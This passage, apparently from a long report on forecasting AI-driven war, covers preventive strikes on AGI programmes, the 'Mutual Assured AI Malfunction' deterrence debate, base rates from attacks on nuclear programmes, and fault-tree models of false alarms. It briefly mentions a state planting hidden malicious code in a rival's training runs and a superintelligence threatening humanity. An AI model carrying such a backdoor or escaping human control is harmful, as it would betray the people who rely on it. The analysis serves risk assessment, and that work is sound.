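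Burdette and Demelash find an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, particularly if they think change will be rapid and whoever builds it first will stay ahead. The leaders must also believe they can use force without setting off a general war that would be just as bad. Clark points out that the speed of adoption matters a great deal. A state that is behind can hope to catch up if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, but waiting looks more dangerous if AI begins to improve itself and quickly changes the military balance.

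Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

The two-period model suggests one possible explanation. AGI might give its first owner a high chance of winning today, like the "much stronger" Norland in the table, which attacks at a *q* of only 0.40. That owner would also know from experience what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to rely on a forecast. But this explanation depends on AGI being useful in war. If the second state's nuclear weapons still work, *c* remains high and the monopolist has much less reason to attack.

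This finding affects the shape of the hazard over time. A forecaster who considers only an attack by the state that is behind will probably have the hazard rise as AGI approaches and fall once it arrives. An attack by the leading state to preserve its monopoly would come later, when a second state was close to building AGI. The forecast needs a separate entry for this attack, with the attacker and defender reversed.

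Rendall and colleagues also doubt that anyone would attack to prevent a monopoly, at least for now. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless activity. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do the same if its rival's AI was clearly undergoing an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors.

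They also expect an AI race to make war over Taiwan more likely, because so many advanced chips are made there. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil to damage AI facilities would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. Such attacks would normally count towards the third class, not the total for deliberate war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers consider an attack much more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it turn an AI lead into lasting dominance. They would start perhaps with covert cyberattacks and go as far as strikes on data centres. The three called this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after nuclear "mutual assured destruction".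 They thought it already described the position of the AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy.

MAIM is a prediction that threats or attacks will stop any state from developing superintelligence alone. It is also a recommendation to make that standoff stable, so that the United States and China advance slowly and safely together. The prediction matters more for forecasting war, and Delaney breaks it into three claims. For simplicity, he treats China as the attacker, although the roles could be reversed, and Russia might have a stronger motive because it cannot otherwise compete.

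| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops ASI | 70% |
| If so, China acts and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the three claims gives about 25 per cent for the MAIM prediction. That figure covers the outcome in which the United States gives way, so it is not a probability of war. The first two claims alone give 42 per cent for an effective Chinese attack of some kind, which leaves about 17 per cent for an attack after which the United States does not back down. Some of that 17 per cent is not war either, because the Americans might carry on in hardened or dispersed data centres.

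"Attack" also covers a wide range of actions here. Delaney's list begins with cyberattacks on training runs and covert sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. It then moves through the assassination of researchers and conventional missile strikes to tactical nuclear weapons and high-altitude nuclear explosions, which would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks the actions at the start of the list are much more likely than those at the end. If, purely for illustration, 15 per cent of effective attacks involved open military force and 30 per cent of those led to war, the 42 per cent would shrink to a war risk of about 2 per cent. Allowing for the chance that nobody gets close to ASI would lower it further.

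Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND responded to the MAIM proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They do not find the threat of attack credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

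Delaney collects counterarguments from several sources, including *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics. On the number of targets, he notes that computing power is still very concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. Moving it underground or spreading it out would take time and money, which might let China catch up. China could also, without destroying any data centres, insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust its own models for military use.

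The intelligence problem seems harder to answer. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, because American AI projects probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. But stolen research plans do not reveal what an unprecedented technology will do once it exists. Many influential people in China also doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, Beijing could be taken by surprise even if it watches the right laboratories.

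Critics of MAIM have concentrated most on its lack of a clear threshold for action. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack with nuclear weapons is an unmistakable red line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and concludes that it does not meet them in its current form. AI self-improvement would be hard to use as a red line because it comes in degrees. The United States could add computing power and lengthen its training runs gradually, without ever giving China a clear moment to act.

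Delaney counters that an unclear line can still deter. No one has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. China could also show where its limits were by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. That might work, but it depends on each side reading the other's signals correctly, and in 1950 the United States dismissed China's warnings that it would enter the Korean War.

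Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage, and that the right measures could make the resulting standoff more stable. Even if their critics are right that MAIM would be a poor deterrent, that would not by itself make an attack unlikely. If China's threat is real but Washington thinks it is a bluff, the United States keeps racing and China must decide whether to attack. The problems critics raise about targets and intelligence do lower the risk of an attack, because they make it less likely to succeed and harder to justify. The lack of a clear threshold could raise or lower the risk.

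Retaliation may not deter China from attacking American AI if the United States threatens only to damage Chinese AI in return. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own programme in exchange for damaging its rival's more valuable one. Threats of nuclear retaliation are more frightening, but they are hard to believe as a response to a small or deniable attack.

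### Would AGI give a decisive advantage?

All of these arguments assume that leaders have something very large to fear. That assumption is disputed, and Fearon, writing thirty years after his bargaining article, is sceptical of it. He thinks AGI could cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only by making a disarming first strike possible or by providing an almost perfect defence against nuclear attack.

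He thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. That involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can make the strike harder with decoys and random movements, and can disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could get around a near-perfect missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, seems to be partly a response to worries about American missile defence.

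Fearon also does not think that enormous economic growth would give the leader much power over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very difficult to invade. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. In the two-period model, this means a high *c* and also a smaller *D*, because the declining state keeps much of its bargaining power.

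People who expect a decisive advantage put more weight on speed. In Delaney's account of their case, a state that automates AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one, then interfere with its rivals' programmes while it built up its economy and developed new weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, but also report the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. They also cite the suggestion that people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions on either side.

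Fearon responds to that kind of argument that policy can't be usefully discussed if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. He admits one large exception, an AI that could control the minds of leaders and officers. He is not sure what anyone could do about that, although he considers mass persuasion on that scale fanciful.

The dispute depends mainly on how much time the defender would have. Most of Fearon's countermeasures use existing technology, but governments have to approve, fund and deploy them. He accepts that their speed and effectiveness would vary with political and organisational circumstances. His case is therefore strongest if AGI develops over several years and weakest if one state gains a large lead in a few months. On present evidence, his scepticism about a reliable disarming strike seems well founded, but some nuclear forces might not keep up if change is fast enough.

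Mueller's point about beliefs applies whoever is right. A cabinet that agrees with Fearon might set *D* at 0.2. With *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.1, it would never attack. Another cabinet with the same forces and intelligence reports might expect AGI to leave it with no chance of winning, set *D* at 0.7, and attack once *q* passed 0.57.

Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first. A war that started this way would be inadvertent if the fear was false, so weaker confidence in nuclear deterrence could raise the risk of both deliberate preventive war and inadvertent war.

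The evidence about leaders' beliefs is thin. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but one cannot tell from a slogan what he thinks AGI would do to nuclear deterrence or what he would risk to get it first. In their view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Delaney's estimate of 70 per cent for Chinese fears of losing power is partly a forecast of how Beijing's views will change as AI improves. If those views change, an attack could become much more likely even if neither side's forces change.

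## Base rates and evidence for a deliberate strike

A forecaster can count how often governments have attacked in comparable situations, even though she cannot observe how much a cabinet fears a rival's AI. The past cases she judges comparable are her *reference class*. A wider class gives her more cases, but they look less like an attack on an AI programme.

| Reference class | Period | Cases | Rate per year |
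|---|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers with a preventive motive | 1900–2026 | 1 to 4 | 0.8% to 3.1% |
| Military campaigns against nuclear programmes in states without nuclear weapons | 1941–2026 | 10 | 12% |
| The same, leaving out attacks made during an existing conflict | 1941–2026 | 3 to 6 | 3.5% to 7% |
| Attacks on the strategic programme of a nuclear-armed rival | 1950–2026 | 0 to 2 | 0% to 2.6% |

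These rates cover the whole world, so the rate for any one pair of states is lower.

### Preventive wars between great powers

Four wars since 1900 were plausibly preventive: Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, Germany's decision for war in 1914, Japan's Pacific offensive in 1941, and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union the same year. Only the 1904 war can be classified as preventive fairly confidently. Writers disagree about the motives behind Germany's decision in 1914 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and Hitler wanted Soviet land whether or not he feared Soviet growth.

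All four wars began before nuclear weapons existed, so the choice of period matters as much as the coding. Four wars in 127 years is a rate of 3.1 per cent a year, but the rate is 8.7 per cent a year up to the end of 1945 and zero in the 81 years since. A forecaster who shares Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI should rely on the later years, while one who expects AGI to cancel deterrence has a reason to give the earlier years some weight.

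A count of wars also leaves out the cases where a state did not attack. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Other states had the same fear and held back, as the United States did while the Soviet Union was developing its atomic bomb. There is no agreed list of those cases, so the reference class gives the number of wars per year but not the chance that a state with this fear attacks.

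### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison because they hit a technology before it yields military power. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports more than a dozen attacks on states without nuclear weapons up to 2007.

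Those attacks fall into eight campaigns:

- Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, 1942–44
- Iran's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1980
- Israel's raid on the same reactor, 1981
- Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station, from 1984
- American-led attacks on Iraqi sites in 1991, 1993 and 1998, which count as three
- Israel's raid on a Syrian reactor, 2007

The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 bring the total to ten.

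Other coders could reach very different totals from the same events. Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes* reports that Iran's delegation told the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that the United States and Israel had carried out 17 waves of strikes on Iran's safeguarded sites in those two years. A coder could count these as 17 events, two campaigns or one long war.

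The count also depends on motive. A strict definition covers only force that a state uses to delay another state's acquisition of nuclear weapons. This excludes Iraq's bombing of Bushehr, which was part of a wider campaign against economic targets, and the 1993 US missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant, which was meant to punish Baghdad for obstructing inspectors. Without those two campaigns, the total is eight.

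The most useful cases for an AI forecast are those in which the attacker was not already fighting the target. Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007 and the attack on Iran in June 2025 meet this criterion. A looser criterion would also include the 1993 and 1998 strikes on Iraq, which took place during its long standoff with the United States, and the February 2026 attack on Iran, which came eight months after the previous round of fighting.

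Fuhrmann also describes seven pairs of states in which one government seriously considered an attack but never carried it out. They are Egypt and Israel in 1967, India and Pakistan in the 1980s (each against the other), the Soviet Union and South Africa in the 1970s, the United States and China in the early 1960s, and South Korea and then the United States against North Korea in the early 1990s. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but her government called it off at the last minute.

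Counting the wartime Allies as one attacker and the 1998 strikes as American, eight attacker-target pairs ended in at least one attack, including Israel against Iran and the United States against Iran. So in about half of the known cases where a government seriously considered an attack, it carried one out. The true share is probably lower, because abandoned plans, unlike attacks, may stay secret for decades.

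Fuhrmann and Kreps find that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. States are more likely to strike when they think the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and a history of violent conflict between the two states strongly predicts a strike. A later reproduction of their analysis produced a nearly identical estimate for violent conflict, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of model.

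The finding about retaliation is hard to apply to China and the United States. The data cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so at most they show that attackers will tolerate conventional retaliation. Individual cases are also evidence against the finding. Fuhrmann reports that Washington held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that Indian officials worried about condemnation.

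The target's political system matters as well. Every attack on a non-nuclear state in Fuhrmann's survey hit a non-democracy. A Chinese strike on American data centres would break that pattern, while an American strike on Chinese ones would fit it.

### Osirak, Syria and Iran

| Strike | Main targets | What followed | Resemblance to a strike on a nuclear-armed AI power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor | 11 deaths, no war | Low: a single vital site, no nuclear retaliation possible |
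| Syria, 2007 | One unfinished reactor | No war; Syria bulldozed the site | Low, for the same reasons |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants, tunnels and other sites | Twelve days of war, including Iranian missiles fired at a US base in Qatar | Moderate: many sites, some deep underground, but no nuclear weapons |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Leaders and armed forces as well as nuclear sites | A war that had not ended by mid-November | Moderate, but the attackers had wider aims |

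Israel's two raids were simple because each target programme depended on one building. Iran's programme was spread over several sites, as a large AI programme would be. The campaign of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's uranium-enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant on 12 June and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began before they could. The IAEA still does not know exactly where it is.

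American officials said the strikes had set Iran back by about two years, while a leaked assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. In 1943, hundreds of Allied bombs on the Norwegian plant delayed production by only a few months. In the strike inequality, the difference between a few months and two years could decide whether an attack looks worthwhile.

The attack also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general told its board that inspectors had not been able to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a year (IAEA, 2026). Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. In November, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at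 IAEA to let inspections resume* that four Western governments were still pressing Tehran to let inspectors back in.

An attack on an AI programme could have the same effect. A trained model's files are much easier to move than uranium, and the researchers who know how to build another model could leave with them. The attacker might destroy half of a rival's computing power but know less about the rest than it did before.

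That uncertainty gives the attacker a reason to strike again. The United States and Israel struck Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the opening strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June, but it did not end the fighting, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), and in early November Donald Trump hinted at attacking Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that on 12 November he claimed victory but conceded that the war was not over.

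Attacks on nuclear programmes come in clusters, with eight of the ten campaigns since 1941 hitting Iraq or Iran. The 12 per cent rate is therefore much too low for a state that its enemies have already bombed, and too high for a pair like the United States and China, neither of which has attacked the other's nuclear programme. A forecaster should plan to sharply raise the estimated risk of further strikes after any first strike on an AI site.

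### Nuclear-armed targets

Governments have considered preventive strikes on states with nuclear weapons, though the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought such strikes were "hard to imagine". Fuhrmann notes that some members of the American elite called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, that Moscow considered striking China in 1969, and that Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona nuclear centre after the Osirak raid but could not persuade Iraq or the Soviet Union to help.

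Whether anyone has made such an attack depends on how one codes two missile strikes on Dimona, the site of Israel's nuclear research centre. Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons, but most observers believe it does. Iraq fired Scud missiles at the centre in 1991 and missed by a long way. On 21 March 2026 Iranian missiles hit the towns of Dimona and Arad, and Iranian media reported that the target was the research centre, according to Michigan Public's *Trump threatens to 'obliterate' Iran's power plants* (2026). *Strikes Near Israel’s Nuclear Research Center Mark New Phase of War* (2026) notes that the IAEA detected no damage to the centre.

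Neither strike looks preventive. Iraq was already under heavy American bombardment, and Iran called its attack retaliation for a strike on Natanz, according to AFP's *Iran missile hits Israeli town home to nuclear site after Natanz strike* (2026). Some of the aircraft at the Russian bomber bases that Ukraine attacked with drones in June 2025 can carry nuclear weapons, but Ukraine was trying to weaken forces that were bombing it. The strict count of preventive attacks on a nuclear-armed rival's strategic programme is therefore zero.

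### Estimating a rate from no events

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so one nuclear power could have attacked another in any of the 77 full years from 1950 to 2026. Statisticians have several standard ways to estimate a yearly rate from a record of no attacks.

Laplace's rule adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without. For *k* attacks in *n* years, it gives

(k + 1) / (n + 2) = 1 / 79, or about 1.3 per cent a year

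Jeffreys' prior adds half a year of each kind:

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1) = 0.5 / 78, or about 0.6 per cent a year

An upper bound answers a different question, namely how high the rate could be without making 77 quiet years very surprising. At a rate of roughly 3/*n*, or 3.9 per cent a year, a run that long would still happen about one time in twenty. (The exact figure is 3.8 per cent.)

If these rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 12 per cent by Laplace's rule, 6 per cent by Jeffreys' and 33 per cent at the upper bound. Counting the Dimona strikes raises all three yearly rates.

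| Attacks counted | Laplace | Jeffreys | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| One | 2.5% | 1.9% | 6.2% |
| Two | 3.8% | 3.2% | 8.2% |

Because there are no real attacks to count, the top of each fraction comes entirely from the forecaster's *prior*, meaning what she believed before looking at the record. Another year without an attack would lower Laplace's figure only from 1.27 to 1.25 per cent, while switching to Jeffreys' prior would cut it in half.

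Other priors are just as easy to defend. Both rules start from a 50 per cent chance of an attack in any given year, which nobody believes. Suppose a forecaster instead starts at 0.1 per cent a year and gives that estimate the weight of a thousand years of observation. After 77 years without an attack, her estimate is 1/1,077, or about 0.09 per cent, roughly a fourteenth of Laplace's figure from the same record. She should therefore publish the range of estimates and say which prior she used.

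The calendar year is also a poor unit because in most of those 77 years no nuclear power was anywhere near attacking another's programme. An alternative is to count serious occasions. If the American debate of the 1950s and the Soviet one of 1969 both qualify, there have been two occasions and no attack. Laplace's rule then gives a 25 per cent chance of attack per occasion, and Jeffreys' gives 17 per cent. A forecaster who sees a 10 per cent chance that an AI crisis between the United States and China becomes that serious within ten years would then put the chance of a strike at about 2 per cent.

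Two occasions are too few to give much confidence in either figure. But this version focuses on whether leaders will come to consider an attack at all, a question whose answer can change with new evidence. It also doesn't assume that we can infer the risk in a year when one state seems close to AGI from decades without AI.

None of these figures is yet a probability of war, because a strike may not lead to one. Two of the four strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran led to sustained fighting, so one half is a possible starting point for the chance that a strike becomes a war. A nuclear-armed victim has more means to retaliate than Iran had, but both sides have more reason to stop fighting. Burdette and Demelash judge preventive war over AGI to be unlikely in absolute terms, which fits the lower part of the range better than the upper bound.

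### Attacks on data centres

Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted the power supply, according to an Amazon statement reported by Fortune (2026). *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* describes the attack as the first confirmed military strike on the infrastructure of a very large cloud company, which suggests that no comparable strike occurred in the wars of 2025.

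According to the same account, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain centre because it handled work for the US military. That is an ordinary wartime reason to hit a communications or supply site, and the aim does not seem to have been to stop anyone from developing advanced AI.

Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran deliberately targeted the data centres to create hesitation about the Emirates' plans for AI infrastructure, and that the attempt failed. This is the interpretation closest to an anti-AI motive, but even on this reading, Iran wanted to discourage investment in a neighbour friendly to its enemy, not to stop a rival from reaching AGI. There are therefore still no known preventive attacks on an AI programme.

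The drone strikes do bear on how feasible an attack would be. Amazon's services in the affected regions were still disrupted ten days later. This is worrying for AI sites within easy range of an enemy, but less so for sites deep inside the United States or China, where an attacker would need long-range missiles or agents on the ground.

They may also have made the next attack politically easier. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection, while data centres have only the general protection that the laws of war give to civilian property. If governments come to see cloud computing as a normal military target, leaders who want to hit a rival's AI programme will face one less objection.

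### Evidence about intentions

Public statements are a poor guide to timing. More than a decade before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, Benjamin Netanyahu said that nobody could "afford to wait much longer" to deal with it. Israel gave no public warning before its raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. William Perry, the US defence secretary during the 1994 crisis with North Korea, said only afterwards that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the North's nuclear programme. The absence of threats against AI programmes today is therefore only weak evidence that a strike is unlikely.

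American statements about AI are mostly about winning. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, along with Trump's insistence that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. These remarks are not evidence that either government plans an attack, but they could still raise the risk of war, because Chinese officials may take them as evidence that Washington wants a decisive advantage.

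In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that, besides fearing a rival's dominance, the United States or China might worry that a superintelligence would threaten humanity once its maker released it. A government with that fear could attack even if it trusted the rival's intentions. The attack would still belong to the deliberate pathway if leaders expected power to pass from people to the machine.

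Intelligence agencies will struggle to tell leaders how close a rival is. In 1991 American bombers did not attack some Iraqi nuclear sites because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. Large data centres are easier to find, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of a system's abilities are often inaccurate. Poor intelligence could lead a cautious cabinet to wait or a frightened one to assume the worst, so it should widen the range of the estimate without raising or lowering it.

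Game theory gives some indication of what leaders might do if they reasoned as a model assumes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, models the United States and China in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Later versions of the model add repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike.

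This result depends on payoffs that the modeller chose, so it cannot show what Beijing or Washington believes. But it gives a reason to forecast sabotage separately from open attack. A government could damage a rival's training runs for years without starting a war, and a forecaster who counted such sabotage as a successful prediction of a strike would overestimate the risk of war.

### Signs of a coming strike

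A forecaster can update her starting estimate as evidence comes in. The relevant signs follow from the cases above and from the conditions that make an attack look worthwhile.

| Sign | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders describe a rival's AI as a threat to national survival | Up | Israel's prime minister defended the 1981 raid in these terms |
| A government asks another state to join or support an attack | Up | Israel did so before striking Iraq and Syria |
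| Someone sabotages or strikes an AI site | Up sharply | Attacks on nuclear programmes come in clusters |
| The two states start fighting over something else | Up for strikes, less for the deliberate pathway | Past violence predicts attacks, but a strike during another war usually belongs to the third class |
| A rival starts moving its computing underground | Up at first, then down | The attacker may act before its chance disappears |
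| A rival spreads its computing over many sites | Down | No single strike would cause a long delay |
| Other states close the gap with the leader | Down for an attack by those behind, possibly up for one by the leader | Followers have less to fear, but the leader may want to protect its monopoly |
| Inspectors gain regular access to the largest AI projects | Down | Leaders no longer have to guess how close a rival is |

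The weight of a sign depends on how much more often it appears before an attack than at other times. If a sign is four times as common before an attack, it multiplies the odds by four, which turns 0.6 per cent into about 2.4 per cent. The forecaster should not multiply for every sign, because many have the same cause. For example, leaders who start calling a rival's AI a threat to survival are also more likely to look for allies.

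Some signs show that a government is seriously considering an attack but not whether it will go ahead. The Soviet Union asked the United States for help against South Africa's nuclear programme, and India sought a joint operation with Israel against Pakistan's, but neither attacked. Other signs are more specific but appear only shortly before an attack. The US ambassador to Israel told embassy staff who wanted to leave that they should do so "TODAY", and American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began the next morning.

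## Modelling how military AI could escalate a crisis by mistake

A false or misread signal has to pass through several stages before it causes a war, so a forecaster can estimate each stage separately and multiply the results, as Martin Hellman did in his model of nuclear war:

yearly rate of war = s × r × f × u

Here *s* is the number of serious false or ambiguous signals per year, *r* is the chance that commanders read one as an attack, *f* is the chance that they then respond with force, and *u* is the chance that nobody contains the fighting that follows. With invented values,

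2 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.002

or 0.2 per cent a year, which is about 2 per cent over ten years. At these values commanders would believe a false signal once in 25 years on average and respond to one with force once in 250 years. Half of those responses would lead to war.

Each chance applies only to the signals that got past the previous stage. Multiplying average chances can underestimate the risk, because commanders are most likely to believe a false signal in a crisis, when they are also readiest to shoot. Suppose two states are in crisis 5 per cent of the time. In calm periods *r* is 0.01 and *f* is 0.08, and in a crisis they are 0.21 and 0.48. Their averages over time are still 0.02 and 0.1. But calculating the risk from calm and crisis periods separately and adding the two gives 0.58 per cent a year, nearly three times the original figure. Crises account for 87 per cent of that risk.

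One false alarm can also create further signals, as when Estmark misread Norland's precautions in the exercise case. A forecaster can allow for this by using a higher *s* in a crisis.

### A fault tree for US-Russian false alarms

The main worked example of such a model is the *fault tree* that Barrett and colleagues built for the United States and Russia. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers use the same method for nuclear power stations. When any one of several events is enough to cause the next step, the model adds their rates. When several conditions must hold at once, it multiplies the rate by the probability of each.

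The tree follows the American procedure for a missile warning. When one type of sensor detects a possible launch, officers hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If a second type confirms it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they then have high confidence in the warning, they bring the president into a Missile Attack Conference to decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles can disrupt a coordinated response. Barrett and colleagues assume Russia's procedure is roughly the same.

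In calm periods an alarm can reach the president only if it is confirmed, but in a crisis a single unresolved alarm may be enough. American warning officers gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the other side's intentions, and needed only two of the three to agree. High tension could therefore count as one of the two before any sensor had detected anything. The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like a missile strike, but this adds little to the total.

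| Input | Values used |
|---|---|
| Alarms from one type of sensor | 43 to 255 a year |
| Confirmed alarms | 0 or 2 a year |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
| Time leaders have to decide | Almost none for a missile from a nearby submarine, up to about 25 minutes for one from the other country |
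| Chance that leaders launch, in calm periods | Average of one in three |
| Chance that leaders launch, in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |

The alarm figures are American data from 1977 to 1983. The last two rows are close to guesswork, because Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion when a leader had explicitly considered launching in response to a false warning, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995. The leader did not launch, and their average for calm periods is the figure Laplace's rule gives for that single case. They knew of no such case during a crisis.

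They ran the model 10,000 times with random draws from these ranges, and obtained the following yearly probabilities of a mistaken launch.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, so the model is better for comparing risks than for supplying a single figure. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 8 per cent a year, so history is only a weak check on the model. They think some of their inputs are probably too high, but the model also leaves out many ways things could go wrong.

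Outsiders cannot easily update the model because the United States stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s. Data on the performance of American nuclear command systems also remain classified, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The model's results do not apply to the United States and China.

The most useful part of the model for thinking about AI is its treatment of time. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when leaders have to decide is then

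P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

where *w* is the time they have and *y* is the average time an alarm takes to resolve. If *y* is 3.5 minutes, about 1 per cent of alarms remain unresolved after 16 minutes and about 10 per cent after 8. A country with 149 alarms a year, the middle value in the data, would have about 12 in a month-long crisis. With 16 minutes to decide, it could expect 0.13 unresolved alarms over that month. With 8 minutes, it could expect 1.2.

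Only the ratio of *w* to *y* matters here. Software that resolved false alarms twice as fast would cancel out the effect of a weapon that halved the warning time.

More time made a large difference in the full model too. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. Cutting the number of false alarms reduced the risk less than proportionally. This is mainly a statistical effect, because fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers reject them. Something similar could happen in reality, though, if officers who rarely see a false alarm are quicker to believe one.

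### How AI could change the number of signals

Better warning software could reduce *s*. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how AI might reduce both *false positives*, which are reports of attacks that aren't happening, and *false negatives*, which are real attacks that the system misses. This effect may be among the first to appear, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will enter American nuclear forces first through early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. But more sensitive sensors could also add ambiguous signals. For example, a state that used to miss half of its rival's launcher movements would now have to interpret all of them.

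Autonomous vehicles are a new source of incidents. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, warn that underwater or aerial vehicles from opposing sides could interact in volatile ways and cause unintended escalation. An autonomous weapon might also mistake a great power's ship or aircraft for a legitimate target. But losing a drone kills nobody, which might make it easier for a government not to retaliate.

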